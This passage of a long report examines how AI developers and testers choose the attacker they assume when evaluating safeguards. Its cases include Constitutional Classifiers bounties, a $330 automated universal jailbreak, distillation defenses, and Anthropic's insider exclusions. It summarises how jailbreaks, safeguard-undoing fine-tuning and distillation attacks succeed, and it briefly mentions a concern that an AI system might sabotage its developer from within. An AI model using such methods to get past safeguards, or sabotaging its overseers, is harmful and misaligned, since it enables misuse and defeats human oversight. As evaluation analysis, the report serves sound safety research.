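A published curve covers only the attacks that testers tried. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. An attack in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt succeeded on 98% of requests to the original and 75% of requests to the version with extra training. The gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%. A developer could therefore publish an accurate curve showing either that the training had worked or that it had backfired, depending on which attack it used.

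Testers could reduce this problem by publishing the most successful attack at each budget. In He and colleagues' comparison of tree search with random changes, the combined curve would use tree search at five messages and random changes at 100. A better attack found later could still raise the curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed at most ten queries, attacked small open-weight models and used no attacks tailored to a defense, so their curves are particularly likely to be too low.

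A cost curve may also overstate the effort most attackers need, because a universal jailbreak can be reused. If one person spends $14,200 to find one and posts it on a forum, the next person can use it for almost nothing until the developer blocks it. The cost of discovery is therefore most informative about attackers who work alone or keep their methods secret, and about developers who respond quickly to leaks.

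Someone also has to decide how much an attack must cost before a safeguard counts as strong. FAR.AI labels safeguards weak if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500 to find, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro's cyber safeguards costs $581 if the attacker runs a quick check first, which makes them moderate, and about $6,200 if not, which makes them strong. Even safeguards rated strong might do little to stop the small criminal group in Zhang's taxonomy, which has at least $50,000 and could pay FAR.AI's minimum cost for jailbreaking Fable 5 three times over.

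The US government apparently held Fable 5 to a much stricter standard. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a single technique prompted the government's export controls. If one working technique is too many, a model would fail even if an attack cost $14,200, and that figure would only help estimate how long it might be before the next technique appeared.

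In its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the leaderboard, FAR.AI asks developers to protect models against known jailbreaks, and easily discovered combinations of them, using defenses that competitors already run. This sets the pass mark by what other developers have achieved instead of by what an attacker can afford. A developer would find it hard to call such a standard unreasonable, but if the whole industry had weak safeguards, weak safeguards would pass. FAR.AI says that meeting the standard doesn't make a model secure, and suggests that governments could require developers to meet it when buying AI systems. A government that did so would accept FAR.AI's choice of attacker, including the decision to leave out attacks that adapt to the target.

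## How verdicts on the same kind of safeguard change with the attacker

Constitutional Classifiers have faced both attackers who adapt and those who don't. Anthropic uses these classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the original design, one classifier reads the user's message, another reads the answer as the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. Anthropic trains both on examples that an AI model generates from written rules about what is allowed.

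Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first tests in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A public challenge followed, which the bug bounty company HackerOne recounts in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) then reported an automated attack on a deployed version by a team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

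| Test | Budget | Knowledge and access | Adaptive? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited bounty hunters (Sharma and colleagues) | 183 active people, about 4,700 hours | The system's design; which answers had passed | Yes | No universal jailbreak |
| Automated test (Sharma and colleagues) | 5,681 prompts | Prompts written in advance | No | Success cut from 86% to under 5% |
| Public challenge (HackerOne) | 339 people, one week, about 3,700 hours | Feedback from an automated grader | Yes | One universal jailbreak |
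| Bounty on the successor (Cunningham and colleagues) | About 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Feedback from an automated grader | Yes | One serious flaw, no universal jailbreak |
| Automated attack (Davies and colleagues) | $330 and 660,000 queries, after months of development | Only whether each query was blocked | Yes | Universal jailbreak |

The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the models range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and the classifiers, questions and pass marks also changed. A difference between two rows may come from the attacker, the defense or both.

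### The version people attacked and the version people could use

The system that withstood the invited bounty hunters refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it too cautious to sell. Sharma and colleagues then trained a second version, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by about 24%. They tested this version with the prepared prompts, so no attacker could study it and adapt. Quoting the thousands of hours of testing alongside the 0.38-point increase combines results from two different systems.

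Even the success rate against a model without classifiers depended on the attack. The prepared prompts succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model that had only its usual safety training. When the researchers replayed a random tenth of the bounty hunters' prompts on a model without classifiers, only about 14% worked, probably because the bounty hunters had disguised their questions so heavily that many no longer asked for anything harmful. Even a model with no safety training gave harmful answers to them only about 16% of the time. The researchers had removed any prepared prompts that failed on a model with no safety training. The two tests also used different thresholds for success.

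The invited bounty hunters got some harmful information. Nine of their 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to the unguarded model's and combined each person's reports, the most successful person had answered six questions.

They still count this as a success for the defense, because they assume an attacker without expertise who needs help with many steps. Suppose a project has ten steps, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting all ten is

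0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A universal jailbreak would defeat this protection because it works on nearly every step. But an expert stuck on only one step has a 60% chance of getting the answer without a universal jailbreak. The same test result is therefore reassuring about novices but worrying about experts.

### How long each person had

Anthropic opened the public challenge in February 2025 and offered $20,000 to the first person who passed all eight levels with a single jailbreak. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) states that of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to answer all eight. Each needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50.

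The 3,700 hours average only about 11 per person. If Anthropic had stopped everyone at 30 hours, it could have reported that nobody answered all eight questions.

The automated grader made the attackers stronger than a typical novice. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from it. A novice would have no grader and might not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. However, Anthropic warns that the classifiers it deployed might be easier to break than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and designed to refuse fewer harmless requests.

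Anthropic also relies on repairing flaws quickly. To test this, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier bounty hunters by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half, and replayed the newer half. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although deployment could take days. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the people who wrote the newer prompts had been attacking the old classifier and never saw the new one. The experiment shows that a repair can stop attacks similar to known ones, but not how long a bounty hunter would need to get around it.

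### The successor, and the experts outside the bounty

One of the original classifiers checked answers without the question, so attackers could get the model to write an answer that looked harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input classifier with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This took a lot of compute, so they added a lighter first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, the first check uses the model's internal activity and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The whole system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

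They ran a bounty on each design and counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Attempts | Serious flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, at half detail |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, at half detail |
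| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at full detail |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None at half detail |

The final version looks almost four times as robust as the original, but one flaw is weak evidence. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 flaws on average. If flaws were found at random, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The pass marks in the last column also differ, and finding no jailbreak at full detail is a weaker result than finding none at half detail.

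The two-stage design comes closest to a test of one defense against two attackers. It passed the bounty, in which no jailbreak answered every question in full detail. But it failed against better-equipped experts working outside the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that these experts found universal jailbreaks for the system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### What $330 bought

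Davies and colleagues attacked the biological-misuse classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they stood on November 27, 2025. Anthropic began testing the successor on real traffic four days later, so the two results probably concern different versions. The attack software made 660,000 queries at about a twentieth of a cent each, more than three times the number of attempts in the entire bounty on the successor. Each query revealed only whether the classifier had blocked it. The attackers used an existing human-written jailbreak to get past the model's own refusals.

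The resulting attack worked on questions that weren't used to develop it. The researchers used a scoring guide to check the answers for specific technical details. The average score rose from 0% to 25.5%, or to 68% with simple follow-up prompts. These averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate what a typical attempt would produce. With 50 queries per question and no follow-up prompts, the average best score was 39.9%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty.

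UK AISI's announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, presents the attack as a sign of what developers should prepare for. It notes that the method took months to develop and that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist people with less skill, less time and smaller query budgets. These statements are compatible, but they support different verdicts on the classifiers depending on which attacker a reader has in mind.

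The classifiers failed against a skilled and patient attacker who can make unlimited queries. That conclusion holds even though the attack took months to develop, because some attackers have months. But the development time makes $330 a poor estimate of the full cost. UK AISI says that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. If that meant four 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour, the labor would cost $16,000, and the $330 would be about 2% of the total.

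The result shows much less about how the classifiers hold up against the less-skilled attackers Anthropic designed them to stop. Davies and colleagues withheld important details of the method. They also watched experienced engineers try to rebuild it from the public paper and confirmed that this would take substantial further work. A novice probably couldn't do it alone. But jailbreaks can be reused, so the assumption that attackers have little skill holds only while successful attackers don't share their results.

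### What account bans would change

The attack triggers the classifiers many times before it succeeds, and a company could ban the accounts responsible. Davies and colleagues ran a similar attack on the classifier that screens messages to OpenAI's GPT-5. It cost $210 and took 800,000 queries. They say they used accounts exempt from bans in that test, and repeated flags would probably get a standard account banned. They accept that, under realistic conditions, the attack would get accounts banned on a range of systems.

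Bans make the attack more expensive, but not impossible. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the classifiers flag half of the 660,000 queries, a new account costs $5, and the company never notices that the accounts belong to the same person.

| The company bans an account after | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts and computing |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of flags (no bans) | 1 | About $330 |
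| 1,000 flags | 330 | About $2,000 |
| 100 flags | 3,300 | About $17,000 |
| 10 flags | 33,000 | About $165,000 |

The same attack on the same classifiers costs 500 times as much in the last row as in the first. A company would also have a good chance of noticing 33,000 new accounts sending similar messages. UK AISI recommends monitoring for such patterns across many queries, and says Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this attack.

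A strict ban rule also affects legitimate users. If 0.05% of queries are flagged by mistake, an ordinary user would get ten false flags after about 20,000 queries, but a biologist would probably reach ten much sooner.

Bans also have to take effect while the attacker is still searching for a working attack, because someone who already has one will trigger few flags by using it. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own researchers later ran the finished attack on 25 harmful biology questions. It got past the latest deployed classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues measured only whether the classifier blocked each exchange, so their result doesn't show whether Anthropic's other monitoring would have caught the search.

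The caveats in Davies and colleagues' paper therefore limit what the result shows about Anthropic's whole service, but not about the classifiers.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

Anthropic was also confident in 2025 because jailbreaks often made the model's answers worse. In a small trial, 24 people with a science background but no experience in biology had up to 16 hours to plan how to acquire a dangerous virus. Eight could use only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group with the jailbreak did no better than the group with internet search, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and Anthropic cautioned that the result might not apply to other jailbreaks.

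Jailbreaking a model can make it less useful to the attacker, but Zhu and colleagues found that this protection weakens as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to science questions and measured how much accuracy each model lost. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its usual accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. With UK AISI's attack, Opus 4.6 lost about 2%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on jailbreaks to reduce a model's accuracy.

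The tests used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than planning and carrying out a project. In a preliminary experiment, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task by 40% on average. Some protection may therefore remain for longer tasks, although that experiment used only some of the jailbreaks.

### The newest models

Opus 4.6 was the newest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, and Anthropic has since released several stronger ones. FAR.AI's search and Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but FAR.AI used only fixed attacks and the bounty covered cybersecurity. Neither result shows how well Fable 5's biological safeguards would withstand an automated attacker making hundreds of thousands of queries.

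UK AISI has the expertise to run such a test but may not always have access to a model before its release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time.

The dispute that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was about what counts as a successful attack on cybersecurity safeguards, which may work differently from the classifiers for biological weapons. The programmer Simon Willison collected statements from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report at Anthropic's request and says she wasn't paid. According to Moussouris, Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix the same code. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, in a manual process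 with several steps.

The government treated this as a bypass of the safeguards. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. According to IT Brief UK, the company distinguished such narrow techniques from methods that override safeguards across many uses. Moussouris argued that there had been no bypass, because repairing code is what defenders need the model to do.

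All three could agree on what the model did and still disagree about whether its safeguards failed. If any help in finding a vulnerability counts as a failure, a model that repairs code will fail almost by definition. Moussouris warns that removing the ability to find vulnerabilities would make the model worse at fixing bugs. The same model passes if only a universal jailbreak counts as a failure, but an attacker who needs just one vulnerability may still get it.

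### Attackers who can retrain the model

Classifiers and account bans work only while the developer runs the model, so they can't stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it. Even without retraining, these models are easier to attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, Davies said that UK AISI had broken every system it had tested, and that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were hardly any safer. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, so Davies credits the improvement in some models to the work companies put into safeguards.

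Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that an attacker could retrain them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they rewarded it for success on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking exercises. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, the retrained model was at most slightly better than other open-weight models.

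Unlike the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, this was a test in which OpenAI measured how much harm an attacker could do with gpt-oss once its refusals were gone. OpenAI didn't claim that the model would keep refusing. Measuring harm without refusals is more useful for an open-weight model, but the result depends on OpenAI's training methods and on the models available for comparison in 2025, and attackers with better methods could later do more harm with the same weights.

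Other researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining, and some reported that theirs held up through hundreds of training steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues retested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and found that changes to the training settings could undo the protection. Even the random order of the training examples could matter. Trying a few settings takes no special skill, and an attacker can do it in private as often as their computing budget allows. A developer who reports results for a single setting has in effect assumed an attacker who tries only once.

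### Attackers who copy the model

An attacker who can't download a model may be able to copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model, called the student, on the answers. The attacker has the student's weights, and the student may lack the original's safeguards.

Some companies and researchers try to prevent this by altering the answers so that they remain useful to customers but are worse for training. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can judge these defenses without knowing three things about the attacker. They write the threat model as

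(Q, D, P)

where Q is the query budget, or the total number of requests the attacker can send, and D is the data budget, or the number of different questions they have. P is the interface profile, which describes what the attacker can send, what the company does to the answer, and what comes back. For instance, some interfaces let a customer write the beginning of the model's answer, and some return the probability of each word.

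Separating Q from D matters because good questions are hard to write but easy to ask again. An attacker with 5,000 questions and 10,000 queries can ask each question twice, or keep retrying the ones the model got wrong. The framework doesn't limit what the attacker does on their own computers, including training the student, because the company can't control it.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a defense that shifts a model's choice of words toward ones expected to harm a student model. They used 5,231 school-level math problems and small open models. The defense's developers had assumed the attacker would ask each question once and train on the answers without cleaning them up.

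| What the attacker does | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Asks each question once and uses the answers as they are | Loses about 40% of its accuracy, at a setting that costs the original model 20% |
| Also deletes repeated passages | Regains much of the lost accuracy |
| Also sends twice as many queries, retrying wrong answers | Regains almost all of it at the three weakest of five settings |
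| Also writes the first word of every answer | Gains about 5 percentage points more, with almost full recovery at all five settings when the query budget is larger |

An attacker can delete repeated passages without extra queries or knowledge of the defense, so the original evaluation overstated the protection even against the attacker its developers had assumed. The other two changes give the attacker more queries or a different interface. None of the changes is unusual, and Libon and colleagues weren't looking for the strongest attack. Their experiments cover one defense, one set of problems and small models, so they don't show that other defenses would fail in the same way.

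They also suggest a way to choose Q. A defense that makes answers less accurate forces honest customers to ask again, so an attacker should get at least as many queries as a customer would need:

Q = D × average number of attempts needed for a correct answer

If the model answered every problem correctly 70% of the time, a customer would need 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts on average, and Q would be about 7,470 instead of 5,231. Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises the average number of attempts. A stronger defense also makes more answers wrong, which justifies a larger Q. At the stronger settings, Q was large enough for the student to recover almost completely.

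Someone determined to copy a model may spend far more than a customer would. Libon and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the attacker's budget with the cost of the next-best alternative, such as training a similar model from scratch. They advise retesting a defense whenever the interface changes. DeepSeek lets customers write the beginning of the model's answer, while Anthropic removed that option starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a test on one company's interface may not apply to the other's.

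## Developers choose the attacker, and outside testers work within limits

Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to stop people without expertise, and it chose that target itself. Developers have a good claim to make that choice because they know how their systems work and who uses them, and they see attacks that nobody outside the company hears about.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company chose which attacker to defend against. Biosecurity experts advised it that making a chemical or biological weapon takes a series of difficult steps, many of which can fail. Someone relying on a chatbot would need its help repeatedly over a long period. Anthropic concluded that universal jailbreaks mattered most and that a single leaked fact, such as a chemical formula, mattered little. It also scans past conversations for harmful exchanges and works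 with security firms that watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which gives it information that few outside researchers have.

Some of that information is risky to publish. Anthropic withholds the details of its biological threat models because they might encourage people to attempt an attack. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic also kept a confidential list of the weapons-related abilities that worried it and planned to share the list with government AI institutes. A regulator who had to describe the attacker in public would face the same problem.

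But the developer also pays for the defense, so it has a reason to prefer a weak attacker. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that Anthropic gave a similar problem as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered expensive protections or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Assuming a stronger attacker can be expensive in the same way.

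### What twelve companies published

Zhang, who proposed scoring attackers on six attributes, also collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 21, 2026. The descriptions concern two dangers, weapons of mass destruction and hacking. These examples show how much they vary:

| Company | Weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
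| Amazon | Someone who isn't a subject expert | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Microsoft | People with a science education; experts with PhD-level education | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; "well-resourced" groups | No one |
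| Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia | No one | No one |

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, published its attacker profile in July 2024. A tester could disagree with its figures but could also use them to design a test. At the price UK AISI paid for queries when it broke Anthropic's classifiers, $1 million would buy about two billion queries, or 3,000 times as many as that attack used. A tester can't do this calculation for an attacker described only as "well-resourced", who might have $50,000 or $50 million.

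Companies could define such labels if they wanted to. Zhang describes a scale from RAND, an American research organization, that sorts people who might steal a model's weights into five levels. A second-level attacker is one person with professional security skills, their own equipment, and a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend.

Magic wrote its profile, though, to decide when a model has become dangerous, not how hard to attack the safeguards. The attackers assumed for these two purposes can differ a lot. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic judged whether a model was dangerous by considering attackers with funding and up to a year to work. Its public challenge that February lasted a week, and the successful attackers took about 50 hours on average. A beginner might need much longer, but an attacker with a year could spend several times 50 hours on the jailbreak and still have most of the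 year left for the weapon.

Zhang also found that companies promise realistic tests without defining the attackers they want to imitate. OpenAI, for example, aims for "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", meaning its testers should get as much out of a model as a capable attacker would. Its policy describes some of those attackers only as "terrorists" or "professional hackers". An outsider can't check whether a test matched such an attacker's abilities, because testers could reasonably disagree about what those abilities are.

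Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published descriptions of attackers. These developers arguably need such descriptions most, because they can't recall a model after releasing it.

Anthropic has revised its policy three times since the version that Zhang surveyed. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives an example of a "well-resourced team": a program with millions of dollars and support from people who recently earned PhDs at leading universities. That is specific enough for a tester to recruit similar people. But the 2025 policy had used "moderately resourced" for state programs and described a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists. The people in the two descriptions have about the same training, so comparing only the labels would give the false impression that Anthropic had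 started to worry about much more skilled people.

Anthropic's description of less skilled attackers is vaguer in the 2026 version. It still gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of their background, but the threshold no longer mentions funding or a year of work.

### The insiders Anthropic left out

Anthropic also has to decide which thieves to defend against, because anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards. In its security standard for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for more dangerous models, it aimed to stop groups including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. It left out state programs that target Anthropic specifically and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

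On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote to this list. The footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. It counted any insider as sophisticated, regardless of skill, if they had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that the ASL-3 protections were in force. It said the security measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments, and promised further work on insider threats.

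Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment "a minor revision" in its public log of policy changes. The policy's own changelog gives two reasons for it. With weapons, the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause that, and only a relatively small number of employees might be capable of stealing the weights. The standard also covered models that could automate AI research, but Anthropic's main worry about those was that an AI system would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft.

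Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had quietly lowered its security standard at the last minute so that it could meet the standard. The company hadn't published how many people had the kind of access it described, and Greenblatt suspected they might be a large share of the technical staff. Criminal groups, which Anthropic still promised to stop, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers from taking the model's weights may not stop a criminal who has an engineer's password. Greenblatt also argued that thieves might want the weights for commercial reasons, and that copies could then reach people who wanted weapons.

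The timing made Greenblatt suspect that Anthropic had not been meeting the earlier standard. Greenblatt acknowledged innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to maintain, and thought most other companies had worse policies. Public evidence doesn't settle the matter, because outsiders could see that the footnote had changed but not what security Anthropic had the day before.

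The objection about stolen accounts is the strongest, but Anthropic had a partial answer. Any employee who wanted access to the weights needed a physical security key and a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. A criminal who controlled one account would therefore still need someone else to approve the request. The same rule would hinder a dishonest engineer, so protection against insiders may have been better than the footnote suggested, even though Anthropic had stopped promising it.

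### Whether a cloud company's staff are insiders

The exclusion led to a second argument six months later, when Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic keeps copies of its models in data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), he argued that an espionage team at one of these companies could physically reach the machines if a senior executive supported it, and could then extract the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it would stop, so Habryka concluded that it was probably breaking its own policy.

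Habryka estimated only about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year. But Anthropic had promised to withstand certain kinds of attackers, whether or not they had a strong motive.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the 2026 rewrite of the policy, instead said that the May 14 amendment put Habryka's scenario outside the policy's scope. He thought "insider" could include people at partner companies and cited a US government definition that seemed to support this.

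Habryka, like the other people he asked, had understood insiders to be Anthropic's employees, or at most its contractors. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, while readers of the policy would expect it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights. He then said he had been thinking of people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and wasn't sure why the policy instead referred to access to systems that process them.

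That difference matters because a data center executive may be able to reach a machine without having permission to open the files on it. If the exclusion covers anyone who can reach the machines, Anthropic never promised to stop that executive. If it covers only people with permission to use the weights, Anthropic did promise to stop an executive without permission who worked with an espionage team to steal them.

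Another participant in the discussion argued that the thief would fail anyway, because Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such protections. A test could help settle whether the attack would work, but not whether the executive counts as an insider. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, resolved any unintended ambiguity, so the company made the final decision on which attackers it had promised to stop.

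Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, instead repeated the definition based on access to systems, which doesn't settle whether a cloud company's staff are insiders. It also gave a new reason for leaving out sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, which was that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025, Anthropic had said that the danger didn't warrant protection against these insiders. Both statements may be true, but the earlier one is about the level of danger, while the new one is about the limits of Anthropic's own defenses.

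### The attacker to plan for and the attacker to recommend

The February 2026 rewrite made this distinction more visible. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but moved its most demanding security goal, which would stop theft by states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes its own plans next to what it thinks every developer should do:

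| Danger | Attackers every developer should be able to stop | What Anthropic plans to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and relatively small teams | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Help with new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more topics |
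| AI that can do the work of top research teams | Users backed by leading states, and insiders up to the chief executive | Run experimental security projects, and log and review all critical AI development |

The second row shows the difference most clearly. Anthropic recommends safeguards that make even a well-resourced group unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably, but it promises only protection at least as strong as what it built against less capable attackers. It argues that if one company paused alone to build stronger defenses, it would fall behind and the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

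Williams and Freund accept much of this argument and prefer an honest policy to promises that the company wouldn't keep. They also worry that other developers will use the change to excuse weakening their own commitments. The new layout is better for readers who want to know which attacker the company assumes, because a company that publishes only one attacker can choose one it is able to stop and present it as the one that matters.

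Under the recommendations, developers that were all bound by a credible safety regime would also not need to count each other as threats to their model weights. Anthropic could then exclude Google and Microsoft from its threat model because of the rules they followed, regardless of how "insider" was defined.

### Testing against the developer's own requirements

Even a good description of the attacker leaves parts of the test undecided. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic required testing to show that attackers with "realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently. According to a footnote, this requirement didn't fix the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark, so someone had to choose all three before anyone could run the test.

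The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a procedure for making and defending such choices. It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. Describe the safeguards that are meant to achieve it.
3. Collect evidence that they are sufficient.
4. Plan how to keep checking them after release.
5. Explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

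Because the developer writes the requirements in the first step, an outsider can easily show that it missed its own standard. Showing that the standard was too low is harder, but a developer that has to state its requirements at least gives critics something to challenge.

Researchers from the institute and elsewhere worked through a hypothetical example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the example, a developer's testers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses that estimate to model how many attackers the extra effort would discourage, and so how much harm the safeguards prevent. It repeats the calculation after release, as new jailbreaks appear.

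A simplified calculation shows how assumptions about attackers' patience affect the estimated risk. Suppose that 100 people a year would try to misuse a model, and that finding a jailbreak takes 60 hours for both testers and attackers. If half of the remaining attackers give up every 20 hours, about 12 will persist long enough to find one. If half give up every 60 hours, 50 will. The testers' result is the same in both cases, but four times as many attackers get through. A developer can measure the 60 hours but mostly has to guess how patient attackers are.

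### Who sets the scope and who can redact

Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to do anything an ordinary user can't. Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer arrangements with outside evaluators in late 2026.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given access similar to an employee's to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

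*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The scope of a testing agreement probably matters more than the redactions for judging the assumed attacker. Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they may not notice that a kind of attack went untested because the agreement didn't cover it. The bank comparison is also imperfect, because a bank can't choose its examiners or end their visits, while an AI company that invites evaluators voluntarily can stop inviting them, as Anthropic reportedly did with UK AISI for Mythos 5.1.

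Anthropic's July 2026 policy has separate rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, in which the company explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. A full review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research to a dramatic degree and the public version is so heavily redacted that its readers couldn't meaningfully judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has reached that level. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can decide that the redactions are too extensive.

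The trust can also request a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic may withhold from them only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticize anything as long as they don't reveal confidential information. They also assess whether the redactions hide anything relevant to their disagreements with the company.

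A reviewer with these powers could argue that Anthropic had assumed too weak an attacker, and readers would learn about it. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would still make the final decision on whether the risk assessment was adequate. The policy also requires an outside check, roughly once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures led to good decisions. Williams and Freund conclude that, until independent review becomes more common, Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework".

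### Reporting an attack that the developer didn't ask about

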